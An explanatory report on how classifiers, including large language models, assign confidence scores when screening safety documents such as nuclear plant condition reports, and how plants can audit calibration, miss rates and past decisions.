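# Confidence scores that cannot be audited in safety-critical document review

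## How classifiers screen safety documents

Safety-critical document review means reading large numbers of reports to find the few that point to a danger. People used to do all of this reading, but many organisations now give the first pass to a classifier, a computer program that assigns each document to a category such as "significant" or "not significant". Most classifiers use patterns learned from documents that people sorted earlier, while some newer ones use a large language model that follows written instructions. The program usually also produces a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 or a percentage, which readers tend to take as the probability that the document belongs to the category. The organisation sets a threshold for this score, and whether a person ever sees a document depends on which side of the threshold its score falls.

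Nobody reads the reports that a classifier dismisses for scoring too low. A wrongly dismissed report goes unnoticed until equipment fails or an auditor happens to pull the right file. How far people should trust the score therefore depends a good deal on whether someone other than the classifier's developer can check what it means and how often it is wrong.

Screening with a classifier suits any field where reports arrive faster than specialists can read them. Drug companies and regulators receive reports of suspected side effects, and a classifier can pick out those that describe a serious reaction. Airlines and aviation authorities collect incident reports from crews, and a classifier can sort these by hazard before an analyst opens them. Government archives can use a classifier to look for sensitive content, such as informants' names, in records due for release.

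### Condition reports at nuclear plants

Nuclear power is a useful running example because engineers in the industry have published descriptions of their screening systems, with figures. When staff at a US plant notice an anomaly, the plant must record it in a condition report, which some utilities call an incident report. The anomaly may be a failed valve, a leaking lubrication pump or an operator who turned up late for training. The report then enters the corrective action program, the regulated process a plant uses to find, rank and fix its problems. A plant can generate 10,000 to 20,000 reports a year, according to *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Manual Incident Report Review by 60%*, a project page from Jensen Hughes, an engineering consultancy that helped build one of the classifiers.

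Reviewers regularly have to decide whether a report describes a condition adverse to quality, meaning a defect or deviation that could harm people, the environment or the safe running of the plant. They also decide whether a piece of equipment has suffered a functional failure, meaning it can no longer do the job for which federal maintenance rules hold the plant responsible. Jensen Hughes' *Using Machine Learning to Mitigate Risk in Nuclear Power Plants* gives examples of failures ranging from the obvious, such as a loss of power to a critical reactor component, to the subtle, such as a part that runs below full capacity. An engineer has to read every report because some failures are subtle.

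*Automating Corrective Action Programs in the Nuclear Industry* (2022) describes a plant at an unnamed utility that spent $1.01 million a year screening about 9,000 reports, or roughly $112 each. Five or six people met four times a week to screen them, with input from another 20 to 30. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the power industry's research body, commissioned the study from Nuclearn, which sells screening software. Nuclearn's two founders led the work, so the study's enthusiasm for automation deserves some skepticism, but it describes in detail how the systems work, often including their faults.

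### From text to a score

In August 2021 Exelon, then the largest operator of US reactors, presented a screening system to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator. Exelon's partners were Jensen Hughes and Idaho National Laboratory, a government centre for nuclear research. *CAP Automation and Informed Inspection Preparation Project* (Alvey, Al Rashdan and Hodges, 2021) describes the system in enough detail to follow a single report through it.

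The report combines free text with yes/no checkboxes. The text includes a subject line, a description of the condition, the actions staff took immediately and the actions they recommend. The checkboxes record, among other things, whether the problem involves a specific piece of equipment, raises a nuclear safety issue or suggests tampering.

Software first turns the text into a number. It splits each text field into phrases of one, two and three words and ignores where in the field they stand, an approach that specialists call a bag of words. For each phrase it compares two frequencies from past reports: how often the phrase occurs in significant reports and how often in the rest. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then combines the comparisons. In the usual form of the method,

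odds that the report is significant = starting odds × (frequency of phrase 1 in significant reports ÷ its frequency in other reports) × (the same ratio for phrase 2) × ...

Suppose 2 reports in 1,000 are significant, so the starting odds are 2 to 998. A phrase that occurs in 30% of significant reports and 3% of the others multiplies the odds by ten, raising the probability that a report is significant from 0.2% to about 2%. Three such phrases raise it to about 67%. This calculation assumes that the phrases are independent evidence, but "valve", "valve failed" and "valve failed open" are not independent.

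The text score and the answers to the yes/no questions then go into a neural network, a program that passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the output matches the decisions people made on past reports. EPRI describes the system at a "Utility A" and puts its training data at roughly 600,000 reports from several stations over four years. This system is almost certainly Exelon's, since EPRI's account reproduces the workshop diagrams. The network produces a classification confidence. The last step, which Alvey and colleagues call multi-metric classification, combines this confidence with the text score.

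The system sorts reports into three bands by score. If a report scores below 50%, the system records it as having no significant impact and nobody reviews it further. If it scores between 50% and 80%, a system engineer responsible for that part of the plant checks it for a functional impact. If it scores above 80%, it goes to a committee as potentially significant. Exelon fitted the bands to its existing practice, so the engineer and the committee do much the same work as before, but on far fewer reports.

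Getting a score from a large language model takes fewer steps. Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian utility, tried one on its own condition records to find those about worker safety. *Classification of Safety Events at Nuclear Sites using Large Language Models (LLMs)* (de Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The team gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the text of each record and a list of criteria, and asked in the prompt for a number expressing how safety-related the record was. At first every score was a multiple of 0.1. The team wanted finer control over the threshold, so they changed the scale to 0–100 and added an instruction to give granular scores, with 53, 14 and 62 as examples. The scores became more granular, but the instruction gives no reason to think they also became more informative.

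### Misses, false alarms and rare events

Significant reports are rare. In Exelon's data, the prevalence of reports adverse to quality, meaning their true share of all reports, was about 0.1 to 0.2%. At a plant with 15,000 reports a year, that is 15 to 30 reports.

Accuracy is a misleading measure when prevalence is this low. As Alvey and colleagues pointed out, a system that flagged nothing would be 99.8% accurate, but it would be useless. In the Canadian trial, about 9.6% of the records were safety-related, so flagging nothing would have been 90.4% accurate. At a threshold of 70, the GPT-4 classifier was less accurate, at 77.1%, but it found 78% of the safety-related records.

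Two error rates tell more. A miss is a significant document that the classifier treats as not significant, and the miss rate is the share of significant documents that it misses. A false alarm is a document that the classifier flags although it is not significant. Alvey and colleagues counted false alarms as a share of all flags, a measure known as the false discovery rate:

miss rate = misses ÷ (misses + significant documents found)

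false discovery rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + significant documents found)

They reported both for the neural network alone and for the combined method, on the reports used to train the system and on separate test reports.

| Method | Miss rate, training | False discovery rate, training | Miss rate, test | False discovery rate, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 0% | 2% | 6% | 3% |
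| Combined method | 0% | 15% | 2% | 20% |

Neither method missed anything in the training reports, but a model can fit the cases it was built on without handling new ones well. On test reports, the combined method cut the miss rate from 6% to 2% and raised false alarms from 3% of flags to 20%. The designers deliberately favoured false alarms over misses, because a miss may have regulatory consequences while a false alarm takes up staff time. However, a 50% threshold on a trustworthy score would treat the two errors as equally serious.

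How much work the 20% creates depends on how common significant reports were in the test documents, which cannot be worked out from the percentages. A plant might receive 15,000 reports a year, 30 of them significant. If the test documents had the same mix, the combined method would find about 29 of the 30 and raise about 7 false alarms, so people would read fewer than 40 reports a year. But developers often add extra rare cases to a test set. If half the test documents were significant, the same 20% would correspond to wrongly flagging about a quarter of all ordinary reports, and the plant would face some 3,700 false alarms a year.

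The other published figure fits the heavier workload better. According to Jensen Hughes, the project had reduced the number of reports needing manual review by 60%, which leaves 40%, or 6,000 a year at this plant. The company's page describes work from 2019, and the system may well have changed by 2021. But if 40% of reports scored above 50%, the score could not have been calibrated, meaning it could not have matched observed frequencies. At least half of those 6,000 reports would have to be significant, but at a prevalence of 0.2% the plant has only 30 significant reports a year, or 0.5% of the 6,000. An outside reader cannot tell from these figures whether the score was badly calibrated, the threshold was different in 2019, or the two numbers describe different tasks.

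The reference answers for what counts as a real issue come from earlier human decisions, so a miss means only that the system's answer differed from that of the engineers and committees who had already screened the report. EPRI puts human error at 1 to 2% for highly important fields, based on anecdotal experience. A measured miss rate of 2% is in the same range, and some of those misses may be cases where the people were wrong. The system may also have repeated human mistakes that were then counted as successes.

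### How widely plants use these systems

Exelon's screening for functional failures was already in operation by late 2019, if Utility A is Exelon, and a pilot of the wider screening was due in early 2022. Utility G, another company in EPRI's survey, handles about 20,000 reports a year. It used its classifier only for recommendations for almost two years before letting the first reports skip the screening committee in 2021. By the time of the survey, about 20% of reports were processed without human review, with a claimed 100% accuracy on severity. Utility D trained IBM's Watson on 750 past reports and then used it to eliminate the screening group's meeting, with 96.9% accuracy on whether a report was adverse to quality and 83.1% on severity. Utility E built a pilot that reached about 79% accuracy, which it judged too low to automate anything.

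Idaho National Laboratory asked whether one model could serve several utilities. Alvey and colleagues reported that a model built on one utility's reports scored 84% on that utility's data and 77% on another's. A model built on the second utility's reports scored 90% on that utility's data and 75% on the first's. A model trained on both utilities' reports did at least as well on each utility's data as that utility's own model, and used fewer input fields. The laboratory now licenses software from this line of work under the name MIRACLE, short for Machine Intelligence for Review and Analysis of Condition Logs and Entries. In *MIRACLE*, Krome, Al Rashdan and colleagues describe the software's output as a confidence score for whether a report is a condition adverse to quality, and promise a plant savings equivalent to several full-time staff. They also say it performs 5% better than other products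 on the market, but don't name the measure or the products.

Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes an October 2026 IEEE Spectrum report that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI tools that year and that most had accepted. The figure covers AI in general, so it does not show how many plants use AI to screen safety documents. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported that the launch behind much of it was NIVA, an assistant that helps staff search large collections of documents. NIVA's search function does not decide which condition reports go unread.

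The available counts for screening software trace back to Nuclearn and its backers. SJF Ventures' *Why We Invested in Nuclearn*, an investor's account of its own investment, reports that roughly half of the US nuclear fleet uses the company's screening product. ABC15's *Arizona utilities plan ahead for nuclear future* (2026) reports that Nuclearn's software is in more than 65 plants worldwide. "Plants" there probably means reactors, because the company's 2025 funding announcement, published by VCAonline as *Company's technology is already deployed in 60+ nuclear reactors across North America*, counted reactors. Both totals cover all the company's products, not just screening. Even so, screening by classifier has clearly gone well beyond the pilot stage.

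The share of screening that software takes over varies. Nuclearn's *Backlogs are risk* estimates savings of some 1,800 hours a year, assuming a plant with about 40 reports a day, 15 minutes of screening for each, and automatic handling of about half. SJF Ventures reports that, for one customer, the software automated 87% of more than 38,000 condition reports, saved over 5,600 hours of engineering time and was 99.95% accurate in "regulatory-critical decision support".

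The 99.95% accuracy figure is not conclusive, because Exelon could have reached 99.8% by flagging nothing. Across the roughly 33,000 automated reports, an error rate of 0.05% is about 17 mistakes. If prevalence at this customer resembled Exelon's, the full 38,000 reports contained between 38 and 76 significant ones. If all 17 mistakes were false alarms, they would matter little compared with the hours saved, but if all were misses, the screening would have missed between a fifth and nearly half of the significant reports. The investor's figure is compatible with either case, so a plant manager would also need the miss rate.

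### Three meanings of "not auditable"

Critics who call a screening system "not auditable" may be making any of three complaints, and one can apply to a system without the others.

People who say a confidence score cannot be audited sometimes mean that the model's workings are hidden. Exelon's text score is fairly open, since an engineer could list the phrases that raised a report's score and read off the weight of each. An engineer could also inspect the weights of the neural network after it, but they do not correspond to anything the engineer would recognise as a reason. Commercial secrecy can add to the difficulty, because a plant that licenses its classifier or sends its reports to GPT-4 may have no access to the weights at all. An overseer needs to ask why a particular document received its score, and whether the oversight requires an answer.

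The complaint may instead be that nobody has tested the score's error rate. An overseer with this complaint wants to know how often the system is wrong at a given score, and whether anyone other than its maker has measured this. A vendor could publish every weight in its model without knowing how many significant reports were dismissed. A plant could soundly estimate the miss rate, even for a model nobody understands, by having engineers read a random sample of dismissed reports without knowing the scores. The published record on nuclear screening provides little evidence of this kind. Almost all of its performance figures come from the people who built, sold or financed the systems, and several are accuracy figures that are close to meaningless because significant reports are rare. EPRI itself calls raw accuracy unusable for this purpose.

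Another problem arises when someone later tries to reconstruct a particular decision. Suppose a pump fails in March and investigators discover that the classifier dismissed a report about the same pump the previous June. By then the plant may have retrained the model, moved the threshold and renamed the equipment, so rerunning the report would show only how the current system treats it. To make the June decision recoverable, EPRI wants the plant to keep, for every automated report, the threshold in force, a copy of the model that allows its exact recreation, the categories it could choose from, the overall system configuration and the input data. At a minimum, it would accept a history of changes to the control logic in the source code, from which someone could rebuild the earlier state with a lot of work. Without any such record, investigators cannot determine which model, threshold and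 input led to the report's dismissal.

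## Where the confidence number comes from and when it misleads

A score of 0.9 may come from multiplying phrase frequencies, from the last layer of a neural network, or from the probability a language model assigned to the word "Yes". It may also be a number that a language model generated when prompted for a score. These scores look the same on a reviewer's screen, but they go wrong in different ways.

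### Four ways to produce a score

A word-frequency classifier, such as the one Alvey and colleagues described at Exelon, calculates a probability from the phrases in a report. The method is called naive Bayes because it treats every phrase as separate evidence, even when phrases overlap. As shown earlier, three phrases that each multiply the odds by ten raise the probability from 0.2% to 67%. But if the three are "valve", "valve failed" and "valve failed open", the longest contains the other two, so they add no evidence and the probability should rise only to about 2%.

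Long documents make the error worse. A 200-word description has 200 single words, 199 two-word phrases and 198 three-word phrases, or 597 features. If each were 2% more common in significant reports, the odds would grow by a factor of about 136,000 (1.02 to the power of 597), raising a probability of 0.2% to 99.6%. The single words alone would raise it to just under 10%. If all 597 were instead 2% less common, the probability would fall to about one in 86 million. Bennett's 2000 technical report, *Assessing the Calibration of Naive Bayes' Posterior Estimates*, gives evidence that these scores approach 0 or 1 exponentially as documents get longer, because extra words do not always add information. Exelon's neural network takes the text score as one of its inputs and may learn to discount it, so these figures illustrate the method, not that system's final output.

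A neural network takes in numbers that describe the document and computes one raw output, z, for each category. The softmax formula turns the raw outputs into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

score of category k = exp(z_k) ÷ (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + ... + exp(z_K))

If a network's raw outputs are 3 for "significant" and 0 for "not significant", its confidence score is 0.953. Doubling them to 6 and 0 leaves the decision unchanged but raises the score to 0.998. Training tends to enlarge the raw outputs because it minimises a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the correct category's score. Raising that score from 0.953 to 0.998 cuts the penalty from about 0.05 to 0.002, so larger raw outputs lower the penalty even when the network already classifies almost all its training documents correctly. The scores are then too high on new documents, some of which the network gets wrong.

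Guo, Pleiss and colleagues showed in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that miscalibration had become a general problem. On a standard set of images, a five-layer network of a 1998 design had an average confidence score close to its accuracy. A newer 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average score was well above its accuracy. Miscalibration grew with depth and width, and when training put weaker limits on the size of the weights, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have established the cause. In one training run, the network got better at classifying test images, with its error rate falling from 29% to 27%, but its probabilities became less reliable, as shown by a higher penalty on the same images.

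Language models also use softmax to choose each token, which is a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A developer can ask whether a report is significant, read off the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next token, and use P(Yes) ÷ (P(Yes) + P(No)) as the score. This measures how likely the model is to answer "Yes" rather than "No", which need not match how often "Yes" is right. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) tested nine language models as yes/no classifiers. Only two gave access to token probabilities, and in those two the chosen answer had a probability above 0.99 in 65% to 94% of cases.

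Token probabilities also depend on wording unrelated to the document. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five open models to four sets of questions fixed and changed only the text before each answer. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers, which asked for a best guess and a probability. Accuracy was the same in both cases, but the average score was below it in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question set after the bare question, and above it in all 20 after the original prompt. These were short free-text answers, where the probability is split among many possible wordings, so a plain yes/no label is probably less sensitive.

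A model writes its stated confidence as text, like the rest of its answer, when the prompt asks for a number. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that training on text teaches a model how people express confidence, but not how often they are right when they express it. Some experimental evidence is consistent with this. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal states contain a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer is right, but that this signal is almost unrelated to the number the model writes. If so, a customer who sees only the text cannot access that signal. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, of 3 to 9 billion parameters, state close to the maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they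 are right.

Readers can also mistake what a stated number refers to. If a model labels a report "not significant" with confidence 0.95, the 0.95 applies to the label, and the probability that the report is significant is 0.05. Sun and colleagues convert every stated confidence c into a probability of the category sought, using c when the label is "yes" and 1 − c when it is "no". Otherwise, a list sorted by confidence would place reports confidently labelled "no" beside those confidently labelled "yes". Ontario Power Generation instead prompted for a number showing how safety-related a record was. A record can be certainly but only slightly related to safety, so a score of 70 is not an estimate that 70% of such records are safety-related.

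### What calibration means and how to measure it

Let Y be 1 if a report is truly significant and 0 if it is not, and let S be its score. The score is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

for every value s that occurs. Of all the reports that score 0.8, 80% are then significant. The definition is about a score on a particular population of documents, so a classifier can be calibrated at one plant and not at another.

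Few reports share exactly the same score, so testers group them. To draw a reliability diagram, a tester takes reports whose true category is known, sorts them into bins by score, and works out two numbers for each bin, the average score and the share of reports that are significant. The diagram plots the second against the first. A calibrated score gives points along the diagonal, and points below it mean that the scores are too high. The expected calibration error (ECE) sums up the diagram as the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of reports in each bin:

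ECE = sum over bins of (reports in bin ÷ all reports) × |average score − observed frequency|

Testers often use ten bins, but three are enough for an invented example with 10,000 reports, 20 of them significant:

| Score range | Reports | Average score | Significant reports | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 9,900 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 40 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.475 |
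| 0.67 to 1 | 60 | 0.90 | 9 | 0.150 | 0.750 |

The ECE is 0.99 × 0.009 + 0.004 × 0.475 + 0.006 × 0.750, or about 0.015, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a calibration error of 1.5%. Yet reports with an average score of 0.90 are significant only 15% of the time, and half of the significant reports are in the lowest bin, where a plant would dismiss them. The ECE is low because significant reports are rare, so almost all the weight falls on the ordinary reports in the lowest bin. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues suggest looking at the largest gap in any bin, which here is 0.75.

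Another common measure is the Brier score, the average of (score − Y)². It needs no bins, and forecasters get the best expected result by reporting the probabilities they believe. The Brier score also improves when a classifier is better at telling documents apart, so a low Brier score does not by itself show good calibration.

### Calibration and ranking

Suppose 0.2% of reports are significant and a program gives every report a score of 0.002. The program is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't distinguish significant reports from ordinary ones. Suppose another program gives every ordinary report 0.51 and every significant one 0.52. Its scores are badly calibrated, but a threshold between the two values would separate the reports without error.

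The second program is good at ranking. The usual measure of ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen significant report scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Adjusting the scores without changing their order can improve calibration but does not change the AUROC, so this kind of recalibration cannot help a classifier tell a dangerous leak from a harmless one.

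A plant that picks its threshold by counting errors at several cut-offs mainly needs scores that rank right answers above wrong ones. If it dismisses everything below 50% because it takes 50% to mean an even chance, it also needs the scores to be calibrated. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the change of wording affected both ranking and calibration. The chance that a right answer scored above a wrong one rose from 57% to 76%, and rescaling the scores could not have undone that difference.

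A confidence score may rank documents well but allow few choices of threshold. Sun and colleagues found that stated confidence, once converted, ranked documents well, averaging 0.80 on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. But it took only 1 to 13 distinct values, with a median of 6, and typically 58% of cases shared a single value. A plant that wanted engineers to check the least certain tenth of its reports might have no threshold that selected that share.

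When the prompt asked for more digits, specifically three decimals, ranking got worse in all six combinations of model and dataset in the study. For GPT-4o mini on biomedical questions, the ranking measure fell from 0.936 to 0.580, while random ordering would have scored more than 0.6. The Ontario team had made a milder request, for granular scores on a 0–100 scale, but this result is a reason to test such an instruction before relying on it. About two-thirds of the documents in the study's datasets belonged to the category sought, so the study did not cover rare events.

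### How well current language models state their confidence

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each question had four options, so a model that guessed and always stated 25% confidence would have an expected Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better).

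The models' scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367, and five of the 15 models did worse than they would have by guessing and stating 25% confidence each time. One human volunteer, with internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, stated either about 25% or 80% to 100% confidence for nearly every question, and its high-confidence answers were often wrong.

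The main conclusion of ffrench-Constant and colleagues is that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. The evidence for this is weak, because the two models compared, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, both have a Brier score of 0.103 after rounding. The five models below the guessing baseline are better evidence, since several of them were reasonably accurate. Within each generation, the larger model also did better than the smaller one. This matters for screening, because an organisation with tens of thousands of documents has a reason to choose a small, cheap model. However, the models were tested on quiz questions, which are very different from condition reports, so the results are a poor guide to how any of them would score a leaking pump.

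### When significant reports are rarer than in training

A score can be calibrated during development and badly wrong in use, even if the classifier hasn't changed. Because significant reports are rare, developers often train on data with extra ones added. Suppose a team trains a classifier on half significant and half ordinary reports, finds that its scores are calibrated on that mixture, and installs it at a plant where 0.2% of reports are significant. This example is hypothetical and does not describe Exelon's system or any other.

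The evidence in a report's text is the same in both places, but the starting odds that Bayes' rule combines with it are 1 to 1 in training and 1 to 499 at the plant. The correction is therefore

actual odds = displayed odds × (starting odds at the plant ÷ starting odds in training)

A displayed 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1. Dividing by 499 gives odds of about 0.2 to 1, or a probability of 17%. The same calculation for other scores gives:

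| Displayed score | Actual probability at 0.2% prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 0.8% |
| 0.90 | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 17% |
| 0.998 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 67% |

A reviewer who takes 0.80 to mean "probably significant" would be wrong more than 99 times in 100. The correction keeps the reports in the same order, so the classifier ranks them as well as before. In this example the error is also on the safe side, since with a threshold of 0.50 people receive every report that is more suspicious than average, though this takes extra staff time and may frustrate the reviewers.

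The opposite change is more dangerous. Suppose a classifier's scores are calibrated at 0.2% prevalence, and then a bad batch of parts raises the share of significant reports to 2%. The odds that any given report is significant are now about ten times higher, so a report that scores 0.30 has about an 81% probability of being significant. A plant with a 50% threshold would dismiss it.

Both calculations assume that significant reports still look like the significant reports in the training data, and that ordinary reports still look like the ordinary ones. A bad batch of parts could easily break that assumption by causing a kind of failure absent from the training data. The formula would then give the wrong correction, and measuring the error would require newly labelled reports.

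### The same model in eight set-ups

Prevalence depends on the plant, but the people who set up a classifier can also change its scores, sometimes without noticing. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) measured this using questions that members of the UK parliament put to the prime minister between 1997 and 2008. Human coders had already assigned each question to one of 21 policy topics. Yorke sampled 1,200 questions, with nearly equal numbers from most topics, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o classify them under eight configurations that an organisation might reasonably choose. The baseline gave the model full topic descriptions, a coding rule and six worked examples. Other configurations dropped the examples, asked for reasoning before the label, or added the historical period or the speaker's party.

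Accuracy, measured by agreement with the human coders, ranged from 68.2% to 70.3% across configurations, and none of the differences was statistically significant. But 291 of the 1,199 questions with complete results (24.3%) received different labels under different configurations. Some of this variation occurs even when the settings stay the same. When Yorke ran the baseline five times, pairs of runs disagreed on 2.78% of labels. Other configurations disagreed with the baseline on 5.0% to 11.6% of labels. These figures may not be directly comparable, because the repeat runs took place five months later and OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

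Agreement among configurations, a possible substitute for a confidence score, is weak evidence that a label is right, because eight versions of one model are likely to share the same mistakes. All eight agreed on 908 questions, but on 191 of those, about a fifth, they disagreed with the human coder. The human label is not always the better one. For example, the coders filed a question about a women's refuge in financial crisis under law and crime, while three configurations filed it under social welfare.

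Yorke then applied a simple review rule that would send any output scoring below 0.99 to a person. Depending on the configuration, the rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of outputs, or about 11 to 490 of 1,200 documents. Under the baseline, it flagged 36.0%, and 83.6% of the unflagged labels matched the human coder's, compared with 69.6% of all labels. The score was therefore useful for ranking, but about one in six labels scoring 0.99 or more still differed from the coder's. Under the configuration that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the rule flagged 0.9% and made almost no difference to agreement, since 68.7% of the unflagged labels matched, compared with 68.5% of all labels.

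The paper gives a reason for caution about the 0.9%. The score was the highest probability the model gave any valid topic code at one selected token. When the model writes out its reasoning first, that token may come before the final answer, so the number may not refer to the final label. The experiment therefore does not show that reasoning raises a model's scores. A review rule can easily depend on a technical choice that no reviewer sees, such as which token to select. Yorke has also lost the raw outputs of the original runs and the cloud environment that stored them, so nobody can now extract those scores differently.

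### Confidence that hardly changes with the type of verdict

An average can also hide which kinds of output have the least reliable scores. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, tested 16 AI systems on a task that resembles safety review more closely than a quiz does. Each system received a hospital patient's record and an audit question, such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It had to find the relevant entries, apply the clinical standard, and return one of four verdicts with citations and a confidence percentage. The study used half of its 750 cases to choose the thresholds for human review and the other half to test them.

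On the test half, with all 16 systems combined, the results by verdict were:

| Verdict given | Share correct | Average stated confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.856 | 0.894 | 0.038 |
| No | 0.657 | 0.891 | 0.234 |
| Indeterminate, lack of data | 0.544 | 0.839 | 0.295 |
| Indeterminate, medically ambiguous | 0.336 | 0.797 | 0.461 |

The share correct fell by 52 percentage points from the first row to the last, while stated confidence fell by about 10. The last row rests on only about 280 of some 6,000 verdicts, but the "No" row doesn't have that weakness, and it matters most for screening because nobody reads a document marked "no". The systems stated almost the same confidence for "No" as for "Yes" but were wrong more than twice as often. The 66% accuracy for "No" would not carry over to a nuclear plant, where almost every "no" is right because almost every report is ordinary.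 But a plant could well have the same kind of mismatch between confidence and accuracy, and it would have to check calibration separately for each verdict to find out.

Stated confidence was still somewhat informative. Within each type of verdict, a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in 61% to 67% of comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on the first half of the cases, at 72.5% and 72.8%, but Sonnet needed less human review because its confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Chatrath and colleagues looked for the threshold that sent the fewest cases to reviewers while making the combined work of system and reviewers at least 76% reliable, assuming that reviewers resolve 90% of cases correctly. Sonnet's threshold sent 29.6% of the test cases to a person, and GPT-5.4's sent 39.2%.

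Coarse scores could cancel out the advantage of better ranking. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its answers better than MiniMax-M3 and was equally accurate, yet people had to review 61.9% of its cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax, because the nearest threshold its scores allowed was far stricter than necessary. Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five distinct confidence values, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a person.

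The figures also depend on what counts as success. In 21.9% of all runs, the system made a disqualifying error in its procedure, sometimes while reaching the correct verdict. Counting those runs as failures lowered the systems' success rates by 4.5 to 13.1 percentage points, but their stated confidence stayed the same. An auditor in a regulated industry might well count them as failures, because a correct verdict from a faulty procedure gives little assurance that the next verdict will be correct.

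## How a confidence score can be audited

People audit a confidence score by reading a sample of documents and comparing their own verdicts with the scores. This works even if the model's internals are secret. However, significant reports are rare at a nuclear plant, so an auditor may need several years' worth of reports to learn anything useful about the miss rate.

### The steps of an audit

Before the audit, the plant freezes the model, the prompt, the threshold and the software that prepares the text, and records the version of each. Yorke's experiment showed how much a change of configuration can alter the scores, so a test of one configuration is a poor guide to another. The auditor also needs reports that were not used in training, because a model may do better on its training reports than on new ones.

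The auditor then draws a random sample within each score band. A simple random sample of 1,000 from a year's 20,000 reports would include only about five of the 100 highest-scoring ones, too few to show whether high scores are accurate. *When is it Rational to Review for Privilege?* (Oard, Vinjumur and Sebastiani) recommends sampling by score band to lawyers who search for legally protected documents. Reviewers check a few decisions at high, medium and low confidence, and the auditor interpolates between those error rates to estimate the rate at other scores.

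The people who label the sample should not see the scores, since a reviewer who knows that a report scored 0.03 may read it less carefully. According to *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024), estimates of how much a search has found are valid only if they rest on independent judgements of relevance, and legal reviews seldom meet this condition. The paper proposes mixing blind judgements into the ordinary review. Even blind labels may depend on the other documents being reviewed. Oard and colleagues cite a finding by Roegiest and Cormack that reviewers judge the same document differently when it appears among many relevant documents than among few. Reviewers may therefore label the same reports somewhat differently in an audit sample with extra high-scoring reports than in ordinary review.

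With the labels in hand, the auditor compares the scores with the observed frequencies. In this invented example, a plant has 20,000 reports in a year and dismisses everything that scores below 0.50:

| Score band | Reports | Sampled | Significant in sample | Observed frequency | Estimated significant reports in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | 18,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.10 to 0.50 | 1,600 | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 8 |
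| 0.50 to 0.80 | 300 | 300 | 12 | 4% | 12 |
| 0.80 to 1 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20 |

The scores are clearly too high, since reports scoring above 0.80 are significant only a fifth of the time. The best estimate of the miss rate is 8 out of 40, or 20%. But the zero in the top row comes from reading 1,000 of 18,000 reports. If that band contained 50 significant reports, a sample of 1,000 would still include none of them about 6% of the time, and the true miss rate would be 58 out of 90, or 64%. The auditor therefore has to report both the best estimate and a confidence limit, which is the highest miss rate that the sample has not ruled out.

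The plant has to repeat the audit when any of the frozen parts change, or when the reports change, for instance after it installs new equipment. In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) warn that evidence can go out of date when the data, the model or the conditions of use change.

### The elusion test in legal discovery

Lawyers have long tested whether the documents dismissed in a review include relevant ones. In US litigation, each side must hand over the documents that the other side has properly requested, a process called discovery. In large cases a classifier often helps find them, and the opposing side has reason to suspect that it missed some.

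A common check is the elusion test. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, published by ACEDS, an association of discovery specialists, defines the sample as a random draw from all documents that the party plans neither to hand over nor to have a person review. Reviewers read the sample, and the share of relevant documents in it is the elusion rate. Multiplying this rate by the number of documents the sample was drawn from gives the estimated number of misses, which is used to calculate the miss rate.

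Suppose a party finds 8,000 relevant documents and dismisses 80,000, and reviewers find 10 relevant ones in a sample of 1,000 from the dismissed pile. The elusion rate is 1%, so an estimated 800 relevant documents were missed. The miss rate is 800 out of 8,800, or about 9%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5% to 15%. That may well be precise enough to settle an argument.

Courts can require an elusion test. The law firm Sidley describes a patent case about a neck-worn cooling fan in which the parties disputed whether the plaintiff had produced all its relevant emails. A court-appointed special master worked out an order with them that required the plaintiff to redo some of its production and run an elusion test. The sample was drawn from documents that no search term had matched and documents that the plaintiff's reviewers had read and rejected.

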